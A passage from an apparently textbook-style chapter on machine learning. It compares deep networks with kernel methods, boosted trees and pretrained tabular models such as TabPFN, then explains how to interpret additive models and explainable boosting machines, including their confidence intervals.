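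The theorem is weaker than its kernel counterpart in one respect. It describes a global minimum, which training may never reach because the fitting problem is no longer convex.

The penalty also applies to the parts instead of the finished function, which matters when judging the benefits of depth. With the skip connection, one tent is 2x − 4ReLU(x − ½) and has a penalty of 4, so ten composed tents have a total penalty of 40. The same zigzag written with one hidden layer has 1,023 bends of size 2,048 and a penalty of about 2.1 million. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, attribute such reductions to repeated rescaling. Doubling the output of each of ten layers multiplies the final output by 1,024 but only doubles the sum of the penalties.

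They define a norm for functions such that doubling a function always doubles its norm. For ReLU networks with one input, they prove that adding layers can lower this norm by at most a fixed factor, no matter how many are added. The zigzag's norm stays large at every depth, even though 20 units are enough to build it. With several inputs, the same result implies that deep networks with a small norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any straight line.

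Depth still adds something when there is more than one input. The pyramid

ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

has a finite norm with two hidden layers and takes only five units, two for each absolute value and one for the outer ReLU. With one hidden layer its norm is infinite. Each unit in a single layer creates a crease that runs across the whole plane, while the pyramid's edges stop at its corners and the function is flat everywhere outside. Nakhleh and Nowak note that few other examples of this kind have been found, and that it is still unknown which functions each further layer adds.

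## Testing on data whether composition pays

The proofs that compositions can outperform sums concern functions that theorists chose or built. Nobody knows the function behind a set of photographs or a table of loan records, so testing whether composition helps there requires fitting both kinds of model and comparing their errors on new examples. But if a network beats an unrelated baseline, the cause could be its architecture, its tuning or its learned features. It is more informative to compare the network with a version that differs only in being unable to learn features.

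### A linear version of the same network

Recall that while the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a network is approximately its untrained version f₀ plus a weighted sum of fixed basis functions:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ φⱼ(x)Δθⱼ, where φⱼ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ at θ₀

If we treat the approximation as exact, we get the linearized network, and fitting the weight changes Δθⱼ is linear regression.

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these features:

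K(x, z) = Σ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(z)

Its role becomes clear from one step of gradient descent. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ as the error on example i, each weight changes by −η Σ eᵢφⱼ(xᵢ). Substituting these changes into the linearization gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ K(x, xᵢ)eᵢ

An error at one training example therefore shifts the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel value between the two inputs.

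The single hinge a·ReLU(x − c) from the five-point example has only two such features. At the starting values a = 1 and c = 1, the derivative for a is (x − 1)₊, and the derivative for c is −1 to the right of the knot and 0 to the left. The kernel value for the inputs 3 and 4 is therefore 2·3 + 1 = 7. Pairing 3 with 2 and with itself gives 3 and 5. The errors at 2, 3 and 4 are all 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula gives a change in f(3) of −0.1(3 + 5 + 7) = −1.5. The actual step changed a to 0.4 and c to 1.3, which lowers f(3) from 2 to 0.68, a change of −1.32. The difference of 0.18 is the product of the two parameter changes, which linearization leaves out.

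Training the linearized hinge to the end gives Δa = 0 and Δc = 1. The resulting function equals 0 up to x = 1 and x − 2 beyond it, which fits all five points exactly, as the true hinge does. But the linearized model cannot move its knot from x = 1, so it drops to −1 just past that point and rises back to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1.5 it predicts −0.5, where the hinge (x − 2)₊ gives 0. Only a new data point between 1 and 2 could distinguish the two models.

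### Lazy training

If the kernel keeps its starting value throughout training, the linearization is exact. For squared error, training to the end then gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs, and the f₀ in the brackets lists the untrained network's predictions for those inputs. This is kernel regression, a linear method, and researchers call such training lazy because each weight hardly moves. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) traces the result to a 2018 paper by Arthur Jacot and co-authors. The result holds for fully connected networks with suitably scaled random weights, in the limit of infinite width and very small learning rates.

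Width alone does not make a network lazy, because the hidden features of an infinitely wide network still change during training under a different scaling of the weights and learning rates, called μP. The scaling matters for depth too. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a proof by Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the tangent kernels of fully connected networks have the same representational power at every depth. A fully connected network that trains lazily therefore loses much of depth's theoretical advantage.

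St-Arnaud and colleagues also dispute the common claim that lazy networks learn no features. As the width grows, the change in each hidden unit shrinks to zero, but in their experiments the combined change across the last hidden layer did not. They also prove that this layer's activations do not stay constant. The prediction still comes from a fixed kernel, so a lazy network learns only functions that kernel regression could find.

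### Three tests for learned features

The simplest test compares the error on new data of a fully trained network with that of the same network when only its last layer is trained. In the second case, the hidden layers stay frozen at their random starting weights, and the output weights are fitted by ridge regression. At infinite width, this procedure becomes kernel ridge regression with the neural network Gaussian process kernel. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that this kernel usually classified images better than the tangent kernel did, with about half the memory and computation.

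A second test trains the linearized network, which has as many adjustable weights as the original. A poor score on this test can be misleading, because training may not have finished. Lee and colleagues linearized a convolutional network with pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image, and trained it on CIFAR-10. After more than 10 million steps, it still classified fewer than 90% of the training images correctly, and it scored about 70% on the test images. Pooling had made the problem about a thousand times worse conditioned, so gradient descent had not finished fitting the training data. When the data set is small enough, solving the kernel equations directly avoids this difficulty.

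The third test measures how far the tangent kernel moves during training. The movement score is 1 minus the centred alignment between the kernel's matrices on the same examples before and after training. Centred alignment is a similarity score that equals 1 when the centred matrices differ only in scale. In the five-point example, moving the knot from 1 to just short of 2 lowers the kernel value for inputs 3 and 4 from 7 to about 3. The knot is then where the data bend, but the movement score is only 0.05.

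A large movement of the kernel also does not show that the new features are useful. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones, which contain nothing to generalise. On CIFAR-10, the kernel's movement did not distinguish the two cases. On staircase functions like those in the previous section, the kernel moved more for correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the network's output by a factor of 100 removed this difference but barely affected the test error.

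Other measures of feature learning did no better. Of two networks trained on 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the one given correct labels had a test loss of 0.0000002 and the one given shuffled labels had a test loss of 6.4. The measures based on the last hidden layer still did not reliably distinguish them. A network that memorises random labels also has to change its features, and a network whose starting kernel already suits the task can generalise well while barely changing them.

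Göring and colleagues therefore compare errors directly. Their feature learning gap is the tangent kernel's error on new data minus the trained network's, with both fitted to the same m examples:

Δ(m) = error of the kernel − error of the network

The gap depends strongly on the sample size m. On the staircase functions, the two methods had similar errors up to about 1,000 examples, after which the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller. On CIFAR-10, the kernel of a residual network performed about as well as the network up to about 10,000 images, and then the network did better. A comparison on a small sample would have missed the network's advantage in both cases, so measuring the gap at several sample sizes is worthwhile.

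| Test | What stays fixed | Sign that learned features help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the last layer | all hidden layers | full training has a lower error on new data | a better architecture could make the fixed features good enough |
| Train the linearized network | the derivatives at the starting weights | full training has a lower error on new data | the linearized model may not have finished training |
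| Measure the kernel's movement | nothing | none, without a comparison of errors | the kernel also moves when a network memorises noise |

### What kernels achieved on images

Images suit these tests because each convolutional architecture has a matching kernel that keeps the local filters, pooling and depth and omits only feature learning. Such comparisons long stayed small because these kernels require so much computation. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines. They also expanded the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 twentyfold with flipped, cropped and recoloured copies, a standard practice for networks called data augmentation.

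The table compares their kernels with the best scores they list for trained networks of the same type. The network scores come from earlier papers and were also obtained with augmentation. Each figure is the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Architecture | Kernel | Trained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1 | 69.4 | 5.3 |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3 | 85.6 | 4.3 |
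| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2 | 96.0 | 4.8 |

The 91.2% was the highest accuracy a pure kernel method had reached at the time. A Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels classified only about 60% of the images correctly, so most of the improvement from 60% to 96% came with the architecture, which people had designed before any training and which the kernels shared. Learning the features added about five points for each architecture. That is a large gain at this level of accuracy, since it cut the error rate from 8.8% with the kernel to 4.0% with the network. On CIFAR-10.1, a second test set, the gap between these two models was larger, at 79.4% accuracy for the kernel and 89.8% for the network.

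Composition therefore helped with images in two ways. Nesting local filters and pooling produced a better kernel even with untrained filters, and training the filters helped further.

Earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that feature learning does not always bring this further gain. Without augmentation, the kernels of fully connected networks beat the trained networks. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed the gap, which suggests that random starting weights had made each single network less accurate. Trained convolutional networks with pooling already beat the best kernels, and averaging extended their lead. Larger learning rates and weight decay, which both move a network away from lazy training, also generally helped.

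The results were closer on other data sets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 categories, Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7% with a kernel, compared with 43.1% and 45.4% for two trained networks they cite. On CIFAR-5m, a large collection of computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a kernel fitted to 1.6 million examples scored 89.5% and a residual network scored 89.4%. None of these models used augmentation, which networks normally use and can apply with little extra computation.

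Kernels also did well on scientific data. In predicting how mutations affect a virus protein, the kernel of a convolutional network beat the best published result on three of six versions of the task and fell short on the other three. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, the kernel of a graph network, which works on atoms and the bonds between them, had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two plain trained graph networks and 0.301 for the best method then known.

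The computation and storage that such kernels need rise steeply with the size of the problem. For CIFAR-10, computing the Gaussian kernel took less than a minute on one graphics processor, while the convolutional kernel took about 300 hours. The kernel matrix for five million examples took up about 100 terabytes. A standard ImageNet picture is seven times as wide and seven times as high as one from CIFAR-10, so with pooling each kernel value would take 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much computation. Even where a kernel would be accurate enough, training the network therefore usually takes fewer computing resources once images are large or numerous.

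### Trees and networks on tables

Most business and medical data come as tables whose columns mix quantities, categories and missing values. Neighbouring columns, unlike neighbouring pixels, have no special relation to each other, so convolution offers no advantage. For a long time boosted trees performed best on such data, and ordinary networks usually needed carefully prepared inputs to compete.

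Published comparisons gave conflicting results on this lead, partly because many used at most a few dozen data sets. In April 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues collected 3,030 data sets in *OmniTabBench*. They compared three programs for boosted trees, several ordinary networks, and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. The version of TabPFN they used could handle 1,815 of the data sets. Trees came first on 31.6% of these, ordinary networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

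The counting behind these nearly equal shares favoured trees and ordinary networks, because each of those families entered several models and counted only its best test score, while TabPFN had one entry. By average rank, TabPFN came first, then the trees, then the networks. All the models also ran with default settings, which hurts networks more than trees, as later results show. In random samples of fewer than 50 data sets, the ranking varied so much that almost any model could come first, so smaller studies could easily contradict each other.

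Jiang and colleagues also looked for properties of the data associated with each family coming first. The figures for each family are averages over the data sets on which it came first.

| Winner | Rows | Categorical columns | Skewness of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Ordinary networks | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |

The result for trees makes sense because a split depends only on the order of the values, so stretching one end of a scale doesn't change which splits are possible. But such averages may not help predict which model will do better on a particular table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of properties on 51 carefully selected data sets. After they corrected for the number of properties tested, none was reliably linked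 to whether networks or trees did better. Their predictions for data sets left out of the analysis were also no better than always naming the more frequent winner. They say 51 data sets may be too few to reveal a pattern. Until someone finds one, fitting both models is more reliable than guessing from the table's properties.

### Networks pretrained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a single network trained on a large number of artificial tables. Some of the labels in each table are hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining rows. A user then gives the trained network a table with labelled and unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels without changing any weights. This is called in-context learning, and networks of this kind are called tabular foundation models.

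TabPFN's network weights are fixed before the user's labels arrive, but its features still depend on those labels, which pass through the nonlinear layers with the rest of the table. For classification, TabPFN-3.5 ends by taking a weighted average of the training labels, much like a kernel method. But a kernel method computes the similarity between two rows without using any labels, while TabPFN can use the labels to determine which columns matter. The lower bounds for linear methods therefore don't apply to it.

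According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while the version of September 2026 has 220 million parameters and handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs, which develops and sells the model, tested it on TabArena, a public benchmark built on the same 51 data sets that Herre and colleagues used. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten of eleven comparisons. The third column shows how much a model's error would fall, on average, if one switched to the best model for each data set. "Tuned" models are averages over many settings.

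| Model | Elo | Possible error reduction | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% | 2 seconds |
| RealMLP (ordinary network), tuned | 1,474 | 14.3% | 49 minutes |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1,404 | 16.4% | 7 minutes |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,394 | 16.1% | 22 minutes |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1,355 | 16.9% | 6 seconds |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1,217 | 19.8% | 10 seconds |

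Tuning and averaging raised the ordinary network's score by 257 points but CatBoost's by only 39. With default settings, CatBoost would beat the network in about two comparisons out of three. The network overtook CatBoost only after tuning, and by a small margin. So if a network does worse than boosted trees in one trial with default settings, that is little evidence of what composition could achieve.

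TabPFN's lead over both is much larger, and it was larger still on the 15 TabArena data sets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. TabPFN scored 2,293 on those, while no tuned tree or ordinary network scored above 1,608. It predicts more slowly than some tree models, taking 0.44 seconds for 1,000 new rows, compared with 0.02 seconds for CatBoost with default settings.

These are the developer's own figures, but researchers elsewhere have found similar results for the previous version. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) work mostly at universities, and none lists an affiliation with a company that develops such models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, their paper, compares 33 methods for predicting which borrowers will default, on 14 data sets, and 27 methods for predicting the loss after a default, on seven. TabPFN-3 and a rival pretrained model, TabICLv2, had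 the best average results. The gains were largest when there were few examples or few defaults to learn from, which is when patterns learned from other tables can help most.

### Where ordinary networks still lead

TabArena splits its data into training and test rows at random. That is appropriate when new cases resemble the old ones, but many models have to work for a hospital that supplied no training data, or for next year's customers. Testing a model for new hospitals requires a grouped split, which keeps all the rows from one hospital on the same side. Testing a model for future customers requires a temporal split, with every test row later than the training rows. The right split for a table also depends on how the model will be used. A bank can split its transactions at random if it is reviewing past ones for fraud, but it has to test on later transactions if it wants to stop fraud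 as it happens.

Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, compared 11 models on 142 data sets, splitting each one as its application required. The study is not independent of the models' developers, since four of its authors work for Prior Labs and others helped to develop TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Even so, it found that the pretrained models clearly lost to the other models on 42 data sets. They were significantly better than all the others on half of the data sets and at least matched the best of the others on another fifth.

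Training sets of more than 100,000 rows and grouped splits explained most of the pretrained models' losses. These models also did worse on temporal data overall, but 57% of the temporal data sets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Temporal order no longer had a significant effect once the analysis controlled for size.

The choice of split can change the conclusion. For two of the grouped data sets, Purucker and colleagues compared how the models ranked under the correct split and under a random one. The rank correlations were only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Under a random split, a model can benefit from learning the peculiarities of each hospital, which don't help with a new one.

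Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 three months later, after adding grouped tables to the synthetic training data. It ranked first overall on a reduced form of the same benchmark, but ordinary networks, tuned and averaged, still scored highest on the grouped, temporal and large data sets. On grouped and temporal data sets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives. Prior Labs followed the benchmark's procedure except that, for some grouped data sets, it gave TabPFN the column that identifies the group.

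Learning features from the user's own data can still help on very large tables. The leading models there were ordinary networks rather than trees, so composition has an advantage over a sum of trees even on tabular data, when there are enough rows and someone tunes the network.

### How much depth these models use

Successful pretrained networks may not need all their layers. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), Cannistraci and Vogt tested eight such networks on 171 classification data sets. These models usually have most of their weights in a stack of 12 to 24 similar blocks, which follows encoders that turn the table into lists of numbers. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced a run of these blocks with a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). They fitted the map by ridge regression, without labels, to reproduce the output of the removed blocks.

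They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Replacing half of the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002 in every model. The pretrained model TabFM, with half its blocks replaced, still beat tuned boosted trees and all the other pretrained models at full depth.

Earlier we saw that layers without an activation function between them merge into one. The blocks here contain nonlinear functions, yet on most of these tables a single linear map could replace half the blocks. But when Cannistraci and Vogt deleted all but one block without adding this map, most models did no better than guessing.

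With one block and the map, the results varied more. TabPFN-3 lost almost nothing, because its encoders already perform most of the nonlinear computation, while an older version of TabPFN lost 0.101 on average. The models that process a table row by row in these blocks had their largest average loss, 0.128, on a data set whose label is a logical rule about the columns. Such rules are similar to XOR and parity, for which composition is clearly useful.

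Predicting quantities also took more depth than predicting categories. When half of the blocks were replaced, the median share of variance explained fell by 0.001 to 0.026. With a single block, it fell by 0.132 for TabPFN-3. A classifier only has to put cases on the right side of a boundary, while a regression model also has to get their order and spacing right.

Removing blocks from a trained model does not prove that a shallow model would have learned equally well, since the extra layers might have made training easier. Cannistraci and Vogt tested this by training a small version of TabPFN, with 1.4 million parameters, from scratch. It did as well with six blocks as with twelve on four medical data sets. Whether this holds for full-sized models is unknown.

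### A procedure for choosing

The evidence suggests starting with cheap models and moving to expensive ones only when a comparison gives a reason to.

1. Split the data in the way that matches how people will use the model: at random, by group or by time. Set aside a final test set and leave it alone until the end.
2. Fit a linear model and an additive model, with penalties chosen by cross-validation. These fits take little time and show how much of the output a simple sum can predict.
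3. Fit boosted trees with default settings and early stopping. If they clearly beat the additive model, the inputs probably interact.
4. For a table with up to about 100,000 rows, run a pretrained network as well. It needs no tuning, but the licence matters, because the free weights of TabPFN-3.5 are not for commercial use.
5. For a larger table, or for predictions about new groups, tune boosted trees and an ordinary network with equal effort, and average several fits of each.
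6. For images and similar data, choose an architecture that reflects their structure. Train it once with only the last layer free and once in full, on several sample sizes.

Repeating the comparison at every step, over several splits and random starts, shows how much the results vary between repetitions. A difference no larger than that variation is not a reason to prefer the more complicated model.

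| Result on new data | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The additive model does as well as the trees and the networks | the additive model |
| Trees beat the additive model, and a tuned network does no better than the trees | boosted trees |
| A pretrained network beats the tuned trees on the correct split | the pretrained network, if its prediction time and licence are acceptable |
| Training only the last layer does as well as full training | the fixed features with a linear fit |
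| A single network loses to its kernel, but an average of several networks does not | the kernel for small data sets, or the averaged networks |
| Full training beats the trees and the fixed features, and its lead grows with the data | a deep network trained on the user's own data |
| The network leads on a random split but not on a grouped one | whichever model does best on the grouped split, if it has to work for new groups |

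When the last-layer test uses hidden layers from a network already trained on other images, a good result shows that the earlier training carried over to the new task, not that feature learning was unnecessary. The features are fixed during the test, but they came from that training rather than from random weights.

If a deep network does perform better, training the same architecture with half as many layers shows whether the extra layers reduce the error on new data. If they don't, the smaller network predicts as well with less computation.

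## Interpreting a fitted sum: coefficients, curves and uncertainty

When an additive model predicts as well as trees and networks, the main reason to prefer it is that a person can read it. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan, and a doctor may want to check a risk model against medical knowledge before using it. How much they can learn from a fitted sum depends on what its terms are and how well the data determine them.

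### Reading a coefficient

Take eight houses, two for each combination of floor area and age, with prices in thousands:

| Floor area (m²) | Age (years) | Prices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 265, 275 | 270 |
| 80 | 30 | 245, 255 | 250 |
| 120 | 10 | 345, 355 | 350 |
| 120 | 30 | 325, 335 | 330 |

Least squares gives

price = 120 + 2 × area − 1 × age

The coefficient 2 means that if two houses are the same age and one is a square metre larger, the model predicts a price 2,000 higher for the larger one. This compares different houses, so it doesn't establish how much an extension would add to a house's value.

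The coefficient also depends on which other terms the model contains. Suppose larger houses tended to be newer, with a correlation of −0.9 between area and age. Leaving age out would raise the area coefficient from 2 to 2.45, because it would include part of the effect of age.

Any prediction splits exactly into contributions. Measured from an average house of 100 m² and 20 years, the same formula is

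price = 300 + 2 × (area − 100) − (age − 20)

The 350 predicted for a large, new house is therefore 300 for the average house, plus 40 for its area and 10 for its age. A different baseline changes the split but not the total. The original formula gives 120 + 240 − 10, which is also 350.

Interpreting coefficients one at a time fails when several basis functions share an input. In a parabola, for example, x² can't change while x stays fixed, so the terms for x only make sense together, as a curve.

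### How precise the coefficients are

The normal equations have the solution (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀy, so each fitted weight is a weighted sum of the labels. If the labels have independent errors with variance σ², the variances of the fitted weights are the diagonal entries of

σ²(VᵀV)⁻¹

Textbooks usually write X for V. The standard error of a weight is the square root of its variance.

To estimate σ², we divide the sum of squared residuals by the number of examples minus the number of weights. Every house is 5 away from its prediction, so the estimate is 200/(8 − 3) = 40. With area and age measured from their averages, VᵀV has 8, 3,200 and 800 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard errors are √(40/3,200) = 0.11 for area and √(40/800) = 0.22 for age. With so few houses, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side, which gives 1.71 to 2.29 for area and −1.57 to −0.43 for age.

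Correlated inputs widen these intervals. For two inputs with correlation r, both standard errors grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At r = −0.9 that factor is 2.3, and the interval for age becomes −2.3 to 0.3, which includes zero. Few of the houses would then differ in age without also differing in size, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

### What the error bars assume

These intervals are only as reliable as their assumptions, the most important of which is that the average label is a weighted sum of the chosen terms. A straight line fitted to the five points used throughout has a slope of 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.99. But the points have a slope of 0 on the left and 1 on the right, both outside the interval.

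The errors must also be independent. Entering every house twice by mistake would lower the standard error for area from 0.11 to 0.07 without adding any information. Patients from one hospital or prices from consecutive months can cause the same problem less obviously. The formula also assumes that the errors have the same variance everywhere, and in small samples the interval requires them to be roughly normal. Ridge regression needs a different formula because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

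Finally, the terms have to be chosen without looking at the labels. Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent inputs, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one that looks strongest. The 95% interval for its coefficient excludes zero with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, instead of 5%. The estimate is also too large in magnitude on average, because noise helped make that input look strongest.

With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairwise interactions, and about 250 would pass a 5% test even if none were real. *The Brute-Force Approach to Identifying Predictive Interactions*, an online text, suggests controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the selected pairs. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. Either correction excludes some false terms, but the estimates for the selected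 terms remain too large. A simple remedy is to choose the terms on half of the data and compute the coefficients and standard errors on the other half.

The last layer of a trained network is also a linear regression, but the formula would give misleading standard errors there for the same reason: the hidden units were fitted using the labels.

### From slopes to curves

An additive model replaces each slope with a curve:

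f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each fⱼ is a shape function, usually centred so that it averages zero over the training data. Its height then shows how much an input adds to or subtracts from the average prediction. With splines, penalised least squares can fit all the curves at once. An older procedure, backfitting, refits one curve at a time to the residuals left by the others, and repeats until the curves stop changing.

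The plots contain the whole model, so a reader can compute a prediction by reading off one height per input and adding them up. For yes-or-no outcomes, the contributions add up to log-odds, which a sigmoid converts to a probability. A contribution of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises a probability of 90% only to 96%. An input's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other inputs, even though its curve doesn't.

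An input can affect the output even if its fitted curve is flat. On XOR, for example, both curves are flat, although the two inputs together determine the output.

### Explainable boosting machines

Splines tend to smooth over sudden jumps, such as a change in treatment at a certain age. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), uses boosted trees instead. The algorithm fits a small tree using only the first input, updates the residuals, does the same with the second input, and keeps cycling through all the inputs with a very low learning rate.

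The low learning rate keeps the order of the inputs from mattering. Suppose two inputs are identical, and a tree on either could capture all of the remaining signal. With learning rate ν, a tree on the first input captures a share ν of the signal, a tree on the second captures a share ν of what is left, and the two inputs keep alternating. The first input ends up with 1/(2 − ν) of the signal, which is all of it at ν = 1, two-thirds at ν = 0.5, and 51% at ν = 0.04, the current default.

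The trees for each input add up to a single step function, which the program stores as a lookup table. The program also trains several models on different subsamples and averages their curves. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025), this step makes the result more stable.

The curves still depend on the details of the algorithm. Since February 2024 the program no longer cycles evenly by default. It adds greedy steps and smoothing, which can change the curves, according to the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. The same data can therefore produce different plots in different versions of the software.

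**Finding pairs.** To capture interactions, the machine adds terms of two inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. It uses a method called FAST, from Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*:

1. Fit the single-input curves and compute the residuals.
2. For each pair of inputs, cut each input's range once, which divides the examples into four groups.
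3. Predict the mean residual in each group, and find the two cuts that reduce the squared error most.
4. Rank the pairs by this reduction, keep the best ones, and boost small trees on them while the single-input curves stay fixed.

XOR shows why FAST makes two cuts at once. As with greedy trees, no single cut reduces the error of the additive fit, but two cuts isolate all four points and lower the squared error from 1 to 0. FAST fails on the parity of three inputs, because the four groups formed by any pair of inputs each have a mean residual of zero.

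On a simulated function with 10,000 examples, FAST ranked ten of the eleven truly interacting pairs at the top in about ten seconds. An older method called Grove ranked all eleven at the top but took almost a week. With 100 inputs and many complicated interactions, FAST needed around a million examples to rank the pairs reasonably well.

### Confidence intervals for the curves

The formula for standard errors doesn't apply to an ordinary explainable boosting machine, because the labels determine the splits. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the curves vary. It is slow and isn't guaranteed to be right. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, January 2026) alters the algorithm so that standard errors can be computed from a formula.

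Their version keeps a running average of an input's trees instead of a sum. In round b, with learning rate λ, it computes

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

If the trees can reproduce a signal s completely, the average converges to f = λs/(1 + λ), the solution of f = λ(s − f). With λ = 1 the curve is half the height of s, so the method doubles it. A second variant leaves out an input's own trees when computing the residuals for that input, and needs no correction.

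With enough rounds, each input's curve approaches a kernel method whose kernel measures how often two examples share a leaf in that input's trees. Like a regression coefficient, the curve's height at x is then a weighted sum of the labels, r(x)·y. Its variance is σ²‖r(x)‖², so a 95% interval extends about 1.96σ‖r(x)‖ to each side. The program sorts each input into at most a few hundred bins, so the time needed to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of examples.

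The proof assumes that the true function is additive, that its curves have bounded slopes, and that the errors are independent with equal variance. It also requires the splits to be independent of the leaf values, which one can arrange by using separate examples for each. The table compares the second variant with a bootstrapped machine on 1,000 simulated examples.

| Inputs | Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Prediction error | Time |
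|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrap | 29% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 26 s |
| 5 | New method | 95% | 2.61 | 0.66 | 3 s |
| 20 | Bootstrap | 51% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 43 s |
| 20 | New method | 95% | 3.90 | 1.00 | 12 s |

The new intervals have the right coverage and take much less time, but using them means accepting a model whose error is 29% higher with five inputs and 72% higher with 20. The bootstrap intervals had poor coverage, but they describe variation in the fitted function. If the test measured how often they contained new, noisy labels, their coverage would be too low even if they described the function correctly.

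On a real data set with 50,000 rows and 116 inputs, the new method trained in 29 seconds and the ordinary machine in about an hour. Fang and colleagues report errors of 0.142 for the new method and 0.013 for the ordinary machine, a large loss of accuracy unless one figure is a misprint. On three smaller data sets, the two methods had similar errors. The intervals apply to single-input curves, and extending them to pairs that share an input will need further theory.

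### When several sets of curves fit equally well

Intervals for curves mean little if the data don't determine which curves are right. For example, adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Centring the curves removes this ambiguity.

Pairwise terms create another one. The XOR formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ appears to have two rising curves and an interaction. The same function is also

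½ − 2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

which has no single-input curves at all. The usual convention requires a pairwise term to average zero over each of its inputs, which selects the second form when all four input combinations are equally common. Without such a rule, the heat maps can absorb effects that belong in the curves.

Related inputs cause a more serious problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) defines concurvity as a linear dependence between the inputs after each has passed through some curve. If a combination of curves adds up to zero on the data, adding any multiple of it to the model does not change the fit. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 proof that, with quadratic penalties, the curves are unique if there is no concurvity.

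An experiment by Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, shows how misleading the plots can be. They simulated an output from this equation:

y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

Another input, x₃, did not appear in it, but x₅ was x₃² plus a little noise, so x₃⁶ was nearly equal to x₅³. An additive model using x₁, x₅ and x₆ had a test error of 0.528, and one using x₁, x₃ and x₆ had 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that x₃ directly affects the output and that x₅ is irrelevant. This mistake would hardly affect predictions on similar data, but it would mislead anyone planning to change x₅.

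Algorithms divide an effect between two identical inputs by convention. Ridge regression and explainable boosting split it about equally. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* proposes a penalty on correlation between the curves' outputs, which makes the model use just one of the two inputs, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues found that curves can become less correlated under this penalty and still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. They recommend showing experts several models that fit about equally well instead of a single set of plots.

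In linear regression, large standard errors are a sign of this ambiguity. The new intervals for boosting machines may not reveal it, because the proof for the second variant excludes inputs whose trees smooth the data in nearly the same way.

### Which sums a person can read

A sum is not always interpretable, although people often call additive models interpretable because they are sums. Kernel machines and ensembles of a thousand deep trees are also sums. Lou and colleagues class boosted trees and support vector machines with Gaussian kernels as hard to interpret, along with deep networks. In the digit classifiers described earlier, a degree-3 kernel used about 148 support vectors per digit, and each support vector added a term that depended on all 256 pixels.

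How easily a fitted sum can be interpreted depends on how many inputs each term has and how many terms remain after combining those with the same inputs. A million trees that split only on age add up to one curve. Trees of depth six seldom combine this way, because each leaf can depend on up to six inputs, and there are 38,760 ways to choose six inputs from 20.

| Model | Inputs per term | What there is to read |
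|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 inputs | 1 | 10 numbers |
| Additive model, 10 inputs | 1 | 10 curves |
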